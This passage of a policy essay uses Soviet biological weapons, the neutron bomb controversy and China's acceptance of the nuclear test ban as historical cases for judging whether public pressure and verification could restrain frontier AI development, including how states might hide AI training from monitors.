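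They also had some reason to distrust Washington. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 report in which the American government accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive biological programme and of helping to make and use toxin weapons. The toxin charge rested largely on "yellow rain", a substance that refugees from Laos and Cambodia said had been used in chemical attacks. Meselson and others found that the samples consisted mostly of bee droppings. The American government was right about the programme, but it made that accusation alongside one that many scientists considered wrong.

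Outsiders could investigate only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the epidemic from research done on visits in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families. They inspected graves and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been in early April.

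The team could place 66 patients on a map. Sixty of them had worked, lived or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, running from a military laboratory called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the airport narrowed down the date, because the wind blew along the line for most of Monday 2 April and seldom did so again that month. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes at an army base beside the laboratory, and those classes had begun that Monday.

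Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. They counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores. According to Infection Control Today, Alibek said that a faulty filter at a spore production plant had let the spores out.

This was excellent detective work, but it came more than fourteen years after the American accusation, and the investigators needed permission to enter the country. They proved where the anthrax came from but could not establish what the laboratory had been doing with it. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine.

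### Defectors and private pressure

Public accusations did not stop the programme in the 1980s. Western governments learned its scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He said the work had troubled his conscience.

Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush did not publicise what he told them, because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev to stay in power and were negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms. In 1990 they and their ambassadors raised the matter privately. Moscow denied having an offensive programme but agreed to let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek, who helped prepare for the visit, later described how staff cleaned up the sites and rehearsed cover stories. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the papers of a Soviet arms control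 official, shows that officials had been preparing for possible foreign visits since the late 1980s.

Nixon's announcement had not persuaded Alibek that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a return visit to American sites, looked inside the buildings and found no sign of a weapons programme. He left for the United States the following year.

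Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged the programme in April 1992 and ordered it to stop. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk epidemic. He had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened. Within months the head of his own disarmament committee doubted that the infection came from the laboratory. An agreement with Britain and the United States in September 1992 provided for further visits, but these ended in the mid-1990s without reaching the main military laboratories.

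Public opinion probably wasn't what led to Yeltsin's admission. His government was nearly bankrupt and wanted Western help, and Congress had made American money for dismantling Soviet weapons conditional on a commitment to arms control agreements. Exposing a Soviet secret also did him less harm than it would have done Gorbachev. The norm did help, by giving Pasechnik a reason to talk and giving Thatcher and Bush an accusation that Moscow could not simply dismiss. But Thatcher and Bush still needed an insider, and they relied on private talks in which Gorbachev had much else to lose.

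### Hidden but never defended

Throughout these years the Soviet Union lied about its biological weapons programme rather than claim a right to have one. It could have left the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, or argued that its security required an exception.

On the more hopeful reading, states go to such trouble to hide something only when they fear the judgment of others. In its Nicaragua ruling, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but appeals to exceptions within it confirms the rule. A state that breaks a rule and denies it does much the same. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because Moscow could not threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having. Nor could other governments cite the Soviet example to justify their own weapons. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes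 that no state today declares that it has or wants biological weapons, or argues that using them in war is legitimate.

The programme grew after Moscow signed the treaty, which supports a less hopeful reading. Armies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to shame. The Soviet Union had hidden its biological work for decades before 1972, while international law banned only the use of such weapons, and exposure might have led the United States to restart its own programme. The treaty may even have helped Moscow, because it gave the Soviet military a near monopoly and made Western governments less inclined to look for violations. The low chance of exposure made violations worth the risk, even though exposure would have severely damaged the Soviet Union's reputation.

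Both readings are partly right, but the second matters more for the claim about AI. The norm shaped what Soviet officials said about biological weapons far more than whether they built them. Such a norm still has some value if the danger of a weapon lies mainly in its use or the threat of its use. It would help little with superintelligence, since a secret project could lose control of its AI as easily as an open one, and perhaps more easily, because outside scientists could not criticise its precautions. Nor could the public object, just as the residents of Sverdlovsk could not object to the laboratory's work because they did not know about it.

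Yeltsin's order may not have ended the programme either. The US State Department (2025) assesses in its April compliance report that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of the convention, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. The report cites continuing renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weaponising viruses, and annual declarations in which Russia repeatedly reports nothing new. The department imposed sanctions on Russian agencies and companies in 2024. Russia denies the charge, and the unclassified report gives outsiders little evidence for judging it. An article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* notes that the department first stated this finding explicitly in 2021, yet did not raise it formally under the convention.

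China's record is also in dispute. In the same report, the State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which would mean it violated the convention for several years after joining in 1984. The department says that China has never disclosed the programme, and has no information that China ever destroyed what it produced. The department is also concerned about current military research on toxins, but has not found that China has a weapons programme today.

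The United States has also been secretive about its biological work. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets. A few weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government called the project defensive, but some officials had worried that it broke the convention.

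Without trusted inspectors, any government can make an accusation. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate alleged biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while three members voted against and ten abstained, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*. Russia repeated the accusation in June 2026. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry cited American documents about laboratories in Ukraine that studied the pathogens that cause plague and anthrax. Public health laboratories also study these pathogens, so the documents do not settle whether anyone made weapons. The norm against biological weapons is strong enough that Russia wants to invoke it, but outsiders often have little basis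 for judging an accusation except which government seems more trustworthy.

### Hiding an AI programme

A secret AI programme would raise a similar difficulty. American officials knew that Compound 19 was a military laboratory, but could not tell whether it was making vaccines or weapons. An aerial view of a data centre would likewise not show whether its chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

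Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into three tasks for monitors: stopping declared facilities from cheating, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think the first two are technically feasible today. They expect the third to fail first as better methods reduce the computation needed for a violation, because small data centres look much like other buildings.

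They illustrate the gap with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 percent. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without naming the owners. Worldwide, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch works from public sources, and an intelligence agency could presumably find many more. Even a complete map would leave questions open. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that outsiders may not know who is using a data centre, or how much.

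Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough calculation shows how much a smaller site could do. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

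A site of about the smallest size that satellites reliably find could therefore exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than a week. A run a hundred times larger would take the same site more than nine months. So satellite monitoring works much better for a loose limit than for a strict one, but campaigners who think superintelligence could be close want a strict one.

A government could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is concentrated and monitors would have relatively few places to watch. If monitors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for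 hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But this depends on an honest initial count and on access to every advanced chip factory, and a state outside the agreement could refuse both.

Monitors would still have to learn what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the technical checks could eventually give states confidence, but warn that cheats could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most methods to need years of development, though inspectors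 could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

Human sources are the most readily available for now, as they were with Biopreparat. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet case supports their caution. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but about fifteen years passed before a senior insider told the West about it. A secret AI project might need far fewer people and finish within months.

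A leak is probably more likely in the United States, where AI researchers often change companies and talk to journalists. That advantage would shrink if the government classified the work and prosecuted people who disclosed it. A Chinese engineer would take a much greater personal risk and might have nobody safe to tell.

Intelligence agencies could recruit such a person or break into a laboratory's computers without the other government's consent. But Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find intelligence hard to verify. A foreign public deciding whether to believe an American accusation about a Chinese training run would remember that the United States went to war in 2003 over Iraqi biological and chemical weapons that did not exist. The American government could publish its evidence, but it would risk exposing the person who supplied it.

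## Protest against the neutron bomb in Europe, and China's own bomb

Unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme, the American neutron bomb became famous before the US government had decided to produce it. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that kills mainly by radiation, with less blast and heat than other nuclear weapons. NATO wanted it because the Soviet bloc had far more tanks in Europe. The radiation could disable tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns.

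Critics of protest movements often argue that public pressure disarms democracies first, because people in other countries cannot protest. The neutron bomb is a useful test of this argument because Western Europe had mass protests against it, while China had none and developed its own bomb.

### The campaign in Western Europe

On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus of *The Washington Post* reported that an American energy agency's budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". According to van Dijk's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (2015), NATO governments had discussed the weapon the year before without objecting. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, learned of it from the newspaper.

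Opponents feared that a less destructive nuclear weapon would tempt commanders to use it, and so make nuclear war more likely. Supporters replied that a weapon NATO might really use would better deter an invasion. But the opponents' charge that the bomb killed people and spared property was memorable. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the bomb "a symbol of the perversion of thought". *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* (Spohr Readman, 2010) describes how Bahr's dispute with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, of the same party, made a secret government question public.

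The Dutch campaign was the most successful. The Dutch Communist Party organised it, but churches and many people with no sympathy for communism joined in. It collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. The defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned over the weapon in early March 1978, and a few days later parliament passed a non-binding resolution against producing it. On 19 March about 50,000 people gathered in Amsterdam.

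The Soviet Union encouraged opposition to the bomb. The CIA's *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978) includes a September 1977 study of Soviet propaganda. It found that Soviet media gave the bomb little attention in early July 1977 but more than any other subject between 25 July and 14 August. Communist front groups then held an international week of protest. The analysts thought that Moscow had stirred up criticism in the non-communist press, though they acknowledged that some editors had "an honest dislike of the neutron bomb".

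Moscow amplified opposition that already existed. A Dutch member of parliament had questioned his government about the weapon on 28 June, before the Soviet campaign intensified. The CIA later estimated that a similar campaign would cost the United States more than $100 million. Van Dijk suspects this is too high, since East Germany, one of the sponsors, spent only about half a million guilders, or $250,000. He concludes that most of the opposition came from wider unease about the nuclear arms race.

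### What Carter and Reagan decided

Carter did not want to produce the neutron bomb unless an ally would host it, and Schmidt did not want West Germany to be the only host. By March 1978 their officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production but offer not to deploy the bomb if the Soviet Union gave up deploying the SS-20, a new missile that threatened Western Europe. If the Soviet Union refused, NATO would declare itself ready to accept the bomb. The Dutch and other reluctant governments would make no comment.

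Carter rejected the plan because no second country had promised to host the weapon. In his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (7 April 1978), he deferred production and said that Soviet restraint would influence the final decision. He also ordered new missile and artillery warheads that could take the neutron components later.

Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, argues that Carter deferred the weapon because he doubted its military value and feared that using it would lead to all-out nuclear war. This is hard to reconcile with a note Viola quotes from August 1978, in which Carter was willing to produce and deploy the bomb if the Europeans would commit to accepting it. European reluctance remained an obstacle, and public opinion was a large part of the reason. Schmidt had told Brzezinski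 that he would need two or three years to win over a majority of his own coalition. The Dutch government had 77 of the 150 seats in parliament, and some of its members opposed the weapon.

The protesters could therefore threaten governments with the loss of power, and Carter needed those governments' consent to put the weapon where it would be useful. He was also giving up fairly little, because NATO already had thousands of nuclear warheads in Europe. Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, later said that the neutron bomb "wasn't key to the strategy of the Alliance".

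The United States did not stop making the neutron bomb. Viola shows that production of the components quietly began under Carter, who told a West German politician in March 1980 that "we are still building the neutron bomb". In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan approved the assembly of complete weapons, but he kept them in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. The Chinese weapons specialist Liu Huaqiu wrote in *China and the Neutron Bomb* (1988) that Washington kept them in the United States to "mollify public opposition in Europe". If so, the protests still had some influence on where the weapons were kept three years after Carter's decision, though they did not prevent their production.

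The protests may also have helped bring other weapons to Europe. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, lists the "neutron bomb" fiasco among the pressures on Carter to strengthen NATO's longer-range nuclear forces. In December 1979 the alliance decided to deploy 572 new missiles, and the first arrived in 1983 despite much larger demonstrations.

### China's neutron bomb

China wanted NATO to have the neutron bomb. Its foreign minister, Huang Hua, complained to Brzezinski in May 1978 that Carter had postponed production without getting a Soviet concession in return. In 1981 *China Daily* published a cartoon of a protest march in which a Soviet SS-20 missile in a trench coat carried a placard against American neutron bombs.

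By then China was well into its own programme. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015), a study for the US National Defense University, reconstructs the programme's history, mostly from Chinese memoirs and press reports. In 1977 scientists received an order to begin research. That August, Moscow radio demanded to know why the Chinese press had not condemned the American bomb. In September General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programmes, published a poem in the *People's Daily* with the line "Neutron bombs are not difficult".

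One motive was to keep up with other powers. Deng Xiaoping, who returned to power that July, had told nuclear scientists in 1966, "What others have already done, we also must do." Another was fear of a Soviet invasion when China's conventional forces were weak. In 1980 Zhang told a visiting American physicist that China needed to "bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border". Ray thinks Soviet alarm probably made the weapon more attractive to China, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

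Some Chinese scientists did object, but on practical grounds. They doubted that the bomb would work well against tanks with special armour, and worried that it would take resources from the more urgent task of making smaller warheads for long-range missiles. No one had enough influence to overrule Deng and Zhang, so the scientists combined the two projects and carried on.

Between 1982 and 1984 China conducted five nuclear tests related to neutron bombs and smaller warheads. The programme then stalled, as Deng expected 10 to 15 years of peace and moved money to civilian work, and Zhang retired from his main military and party posts in 1985. In 1986 the scientists warned the leadership that a test ban might prevent them from finishing their designs, and the leadership paid for more tests. China successfully tested a neutron bomb on 29 September 1988, but Ray found no evidence that it ever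 deployed one.

China had good military reasons to stop there. Liu argued in 1988 that a neutron bomb was poorly suited to a country that had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, because the weapon's main purpose was to stop a conventional tank attack. So few people lived near the Soviet border that sparing nearby towns hardly mattered. The bombs would also need a lot of plutonium and tritium, and precision-guided conventional weapons would be better value. He still wanted China to master the technology and hold it as a "technology reserve", which is roughly what happened.

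Ray thinks foreign opinion may also have played some part. In his account, the weapon brought prestige in 1977 but carried a stigma by the mid-1980s, after other countries had held back from deploying it. By testing the bomb but not deploying it, China showed that it had the technology and appeared restrained. But the evidence for this is mostly timing. The supposed taboo did not prevent the 1988 test, and Liu's practical objections are enough to explain why China went no further. Foreign opinion more plausibly mattered through China's promise of no first use, since a weapon that contradicted the promise would have made the promise harder to believe.

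### Did protest disarm the democracies?

Code and Dagger's *Traitors Are Bad, Propaganda Is Worse* quotes a Soviet arms negotiator who reportedly told the Americans that their decisions were easier to influence because they discussed them so openly. Soviet propagandists could place an article in a Western newspaper and support a legal march in Amsterdam, but Western governments could do nothing comparable in Moscow or Beijing. In December 1977 Leslie Gelb, a senior State Department official, warned West German diplomats that NATO was creating the impression that propaganda alone could stop it from arming.

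The events partly support this. Protest delayed the American neutron bomb and kept it out of Europe, while the Soviet Union continued to deploy SS-20s and China continued its research. France, another democracy, tested its own neutron bomb and then suspended production in 1986, citing domestic and international pressure. Ray found no sign of similar pressure inside China.

But "disarmed" is too strong a word, because the United States ended up with finished neutron bombs in storage, whereas China apparently had only a tested design. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said his country had also tested the weapon but never produced it. The protests may have weakened NATO's ability to deter an invasion, but no invasion occurred, and NATO had many other nuclear weapons.

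China is also a poor test of whether a closed state can withstand condemnation, because it faced hardly any. Its programme was largely secret, and it did not publicly confirm that it had mastered the weapon until 1999. The crowds in Amsterdam protested against a bomb that their own government might have to accept. They had little reason to think about China and no obvious way to influence it.

### Campaigns against AI companies

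Campaigners against frontier AI also have most of their influence in open societies. They can picket an office in San Francisco, lobby legislators or persuade researchers to resign. Chinese citizens have much less freedom to do the same, and Chinese critics have objected to American calls for a slowdown. A successful campaign would therefore probably slow American companies first.

A company under pressure might also copy Carter and give up only what the public can see, for example by delaying a model's release while training a stronger one for its own use. That might protect customers, but people who fear superintelligence would need a commitment that also covered training.

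European protesters had unusual leverage over the neutron bomb because it was most useful on European soil. American companies don't need to train their AI models in Europe, but they depend on advanced chips made with machines from the Dutch company ASML. A Dutch campaign against supplying those machines might therefore matter more than one against European AI companies, and it could also affect China. It would not affect the chips that companies already have.

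Some campaigners reply that if the leader held back, its rivals would slow down too. Rivals learn from the leader's published methods, hire its former staff and train their models on its models' output. They also save money by seeing which expensive ideas work. If the leader stopped, they would have to do more of the research themselves.

The history of the neutron bomb partly supports this reply. China began its programme partly to match what others had done. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing the design of an American neutron warhead, which China denied. If the charge was true, American work helped China directly. But Carter's deferral did not stop the Chinese programme, and Ray concludes that American decisions did not affect China's final choice. The case doesn't settle the matter, because Carter only postponed the weapon and Reagan then built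 it, so Chinese leaders never had to decide whether to continue after the United States had clearly given it up.

A simple calculation shows why both sides of the argument could be right. Suppose an American company stops when it is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, about the lead that Scher and colleagues assumed. The rival catches up in six months by following a known path, and then advances at half the American company's former speed. Two years after the pause began, the rival has gone beyond the old frontier by:

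(24 − 6) × 0.5 = 9 months of progress

Without the pause, the American company would have made 24 months of progress. Because of the pause, the United States has lost its lead, but the most advanced AI in the world has been held back by 15 months. If the rival could keep up full speed on its own, the delay would be only six months. Someone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it might accept the 15-month delay even with the lost lead, while someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance would reject both outcomes.

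Much therefore depends on how fast Chinese companies would advance with nobody to follow. Researchers could compare how long those companies take to match public American methods with how long they take to match secret ones. A much longer delay for the secret methods would support the reply about followers. So would a slowdown in China after American companies restricted access to their models. The worry about disarming democracies would be more serious if Chinese companies often made important discoveries first, or if they and their government spent more whenever American companies held back. Evidence of what Chinese officials were thinking may come too late to help, since the memoirs that Ray's history draws on began to appear only in 2000, twelve years after the test.

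## China's last nuclear tests and the test ban of 1996

China's nuclear tests in the mid-1990s drew a great deal of foreign criticism, though its neutron bomb had drawn little. China kept testing for almost four years after the United States stopped, then stopped too and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. It has never taken legal effect, yet China has not openly tested since. This may be the strongest case for the power of public opinion, because China's weapons scientists wanted more tests and nobody could have forced China to stop testing.

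### Why the ban cost China more

A nuclear test shows whether a new warhead works as its designers calculated. By the end of 1993 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union about 700, while China had carried out 39. Under a ban, American scientists could still study their warheads with computer models based on those tests, and with lasers and non-nuclear experiments. Chinese scientists had far less data and less money. They also had more left to do, because they wanted smaller, lighter warheads for a new generation of missiles.

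Sun Xiangli, a physicist in China's weapons complex, concluded in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) that a ban would constrain China more than any other nuclear power. Sun compared how mature each power's programme was and how well each had prepared for an end to testing. Chinese strategists also worried about American missile defences, according to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000). China relied on a small force that could strike back after an attack. If the United States became able to shoot down most of the missiles that survived an attack, China might need new warheads that it could no longer test.

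American experts made much the same point in November 2025, after President Donald Trump called for new nuclear tests. Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that they agreed that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

China's sacrifice in accepting the test ban was limited. The treaty doesn't restrict how many warheads a country builds, and China has since expanded its arsenal to about 600. The ban also made it harder for the United States and Russia to develop new designs. A country that believed superintelligence would bring decisive power would sacrifice much more by giving it up.

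### Six tests in 25 months

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France had also paused testing. On 5 October 1993 China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, and promised the same day to work with other countries to conclude a test ban "no later than 1996". China also wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it would stop testing once a treaty was in effect, as *Toward a nuclear-weapon-free world* recounts. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leadership had already decided in principle to sign, perhaps expecting to keep testing until the treaty took effect.

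The weapons scientists then hurried. China carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996. Over its whole testing history it carried out 45 tests in 381 months, so in 25 months it would normally have held about three:

45 ÷ 381 × 25 ≈ 3

Two of the six tests took place in July and August, outside the usual testing season, which Gill and Medeiros see as a possible sign of urgency. If an AI agreement limited training from a date announced well in advance, companies would have a similar reason to rush.

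The tests angered many governments. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, largely because the nuclear powers had promised to work seriously towards disarmament. China tested within days. *Chinese scrutability* (1995), in the magazine Down To Earth, reports that a furious Japanese government announced a sharp cut in aid. When China tested again in August, Japan's parliament passed a resolution of protest and the government froze its grants. According to the same magazine's *No full stops* (1995), China had by then expelled Greenpeace activists who had demonstrated against the tests, and it rebuked Japan for self-righteousness.

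Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie to the west of Lop Nur, formally protested on environmental grounds, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. President Jiang Zemin replied that China understood their concerns but that there was no evidence of harm. In December 1995 the UN General Assembly urged an end to testing, and China voted against the resolution. France, which had resumed testing in September 1995, finished in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing.

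The criticism didn't stop the tests at once. Some analysts thought that China had called off a test in autumn 1995 to protect its aid from Japan, but it tested again on 8 June 1996. It then announced that it would hold only one more test, which it did on 29 July. That day it declared a moratorium, which it described as partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". In the same statement, China praised the scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb at unusual length. Gill and Medeiros read this as an effort to soothe people who had wanted to keep testing.

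### What China won in the negotiations

Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. The Acronym Institute, a British research group, reports that China and France kept the talks from concluding earlier, China because it wanted to continue testing. By September 1994 the draft was 95 pages long, with more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed wording. China wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions, such as those for large engineering projects, which would have left a legal way to keep testing. It also objected to parts of the inspection system. Gill and Medeiros suspect that China made these demands partly to gain time, because it dropped most of them soon after announcing its final test.

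*China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), by Zou Yunhua, a Chinese army officer who served in the delegation, identifies two points on which China held firm until late in the talks. The first was the risk that other countries would abuse inspections. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection, which is more than a simple majority. The second was that every country able to test must join before the treaty could take effect. The final text requires 44 named countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

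India, which was on that list, refused to sign and blocked agreement in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. China signed on 24 September, the first day it could. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that only the United States signed earlier.

China therefore got a treaty that would not fully bind it unless India was bound too. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* attributes the treaty's failure to enter into force more to China's stubbornness than to India's. But these concessions can't explain why China stopped testing in July 1996. Its 1993 letter had promised only to stop when a treaty took effect, so under those terms China could still be testing today.

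### Johnston's case for status

The best-known explanation comes from the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008). He asked why the leaders of a rising power, who generally saw world politics as a struggle for advantage, accepted arms control that limited them. He thinks working in international institutions can change how officials behave, because they may copy others, try to win approval and avoid disapproval, or become persuaded that the others are right.

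Johnston argues that China signed the test ban because it wanted other countries' approval. According to Ambrosetti's review, *Social States* (2010), he drew on more than 120 interviews with Chinese, North American, Japanese and Singaporean officials and specialists. They described Chinese diplomats looking for compromises that would spare the country condemnation and protect its image as a "responsible" great power. Criticism from non-Western governments carried particular weight because China had long presented itself as a friend of the developing world, where the treaty had almost universal support.

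In Guzman's theory of reputation, a government fears criticism because being distrusted will hurt it later. The Chinese officials Johnston describes valued their country's standing for its own sake. Criticism could sway them even if they saw nothing wrong with testing, because they disliked being the only country that still did it.

Gill and Medeiros found a similar division in their own interviews. The military and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's stature and its image as a responsible great power were at stake. It also made practical arguments, including that the treaty would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry. Gill and Medeiros caution that the government justified the decision by national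 interest and showed little sign of a new belief in cooperation.

This is better evidence than historians have for most cases of restraint, because it records officials arguing about image while the military still wanted to test. But Johnston's interviews took place between 1996 and 2001 and were all anonymous, as Olson (2012) notes in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, so other researchers can't easily check them. Diplomats are also the officials most likely to think image was decisive, since protecting it was their job. What the top leaders said to each other remains unknown.

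Johnston also discusses cases in which criticism failed. China refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and it rejected foreign appeals over human rights. China was not alone in either case. The United States and Russia also stayed out of the landmine treaty, and many developing countries sided with China on human rights. This suggests that condemnation of a Chinese AI project would have little effect while American companies were doing the same thing, but it might have more if the United States had already stopped.

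*Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy towards China, accepts that no side payments or material threats were needed but explains China's decision differently. It argues that the United States and its allies held China to its own public statements. China had called for decades for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, and in 1993 it had promised to help finish the treaty by 1996, so refusing to sign would have made it look hypocritical. This kind of pressure also depends on public opinion, but it works only on a government that has already committed itself.

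### Other reasons to stop

China may have finished the tests it needed. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, supposes that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would make further tests unnecessary. China said in 1999 that it had mastered both the neutron bomb and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. But it was answering the American charge of theft, so it had a reason to exaggerate its own scientists' achievements. Those scientists had been warning about a test ban since 1986, so they had a decade to prepare for it.

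China gave up an option that its own experts valued when it stopped testing, although the last six tests probably made it easier to stop. The military's objections suggest that further tests would have been of some use. China had averaged about 1.4 tests a year since 1964, and at that rate it would have held more than 40 in the three decades after July 1996. It might have wanted far fewer, since computer simulation improved and the other powers were not testing.

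Japan's aid freeze was a material penalty, but a small one. The Japan Times' *Ikeda to inform China of resumed grant-in-aid* (1997) puts the frozen grants at 7 billion yen a year, or $56.9 million, and calls the measure "mainly symbolic". Late in 1996 the two governments began negotiating low-interest loans of about $5.3 billion for 1996 to 1998, so the grants were worth about 3 percent as much a year as the loans. China had been the largest recipient of Japanese aid from 1993 to 1995, according to *China falls to No. 2 spot on aid list* (1997) in the same newspaper. Japan considered freezing the loans after the July 1996 test but decided not to.

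The threat to the loans may have affected the timing, but it is less likely to explain why China signed, since China had promised in 1993, nearly two years before the freeze, to help conclude a treaty. The promise is also a problem for Johnston's argument. If the leadership had decided by then, the condemnation of 1995 and 1996 cannot have first persuaded it, although it may have made the decision much harder to reverse.

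Chinese diplomats have mentioned other influences. One former negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had put "great pressure" on China. In an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016), Sha Zukang, who led the delegation in Geneva, credited the arms control treaties of the 1990s largely to the relaxed relations that followed the Cold War. China could accept a limit on its weapons more easily when it did not expect a war.

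Ambrosetti doubts that anyone can separate status from material interest as neatly as Johnston tries to. A good reputation helps officials get money and influence, and a powerful state can organise the disapproval that others then express. He also questions Johnston's use of China's missile launches towards Taiwan in the same period to judge whether Beijing was trying to please Washington. Another part of the government may have wanted the launches, perhaps to impress people at home.

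These objections weaken the claim that opinion worked alone, but concern for China's image still seems to have tipped a close argument inside the government. At the time, the country was fairly safe, had nearly completed its designs and was the last nuclear power still testing. Criticism might have achieved much less if any of those conditions had been missing.

### A ban without legal force

The treaty now has 187 signatories, and 178 of them have ratified it. It cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and nine of them have not, including China, the United States and Russia. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty should generally not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. But nobody can demand an inspection under the test ban until it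 takes effect.

The ban has nevertheless held up well. Bunn (1999), an American arms control lawyer, argued that a worldwide norm against testing already existed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but no other country has openly tested since China's moratorium. Countries may follow the norm partly because resuming tests would free their rivals to do the same.

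Critics of a nuclear test also have much better evidence than critics of the Soviet biological programme had. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a network of 307 certified facilities, with 30 more to come. Seismometers detect ground vibrations, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and other sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth group samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. According to CTBTO (2025), the network detected all six declared tests of this century. China takes part, and Global Times (2025) reported that it began the certification of two more seismic stations on its territory in October 2025.

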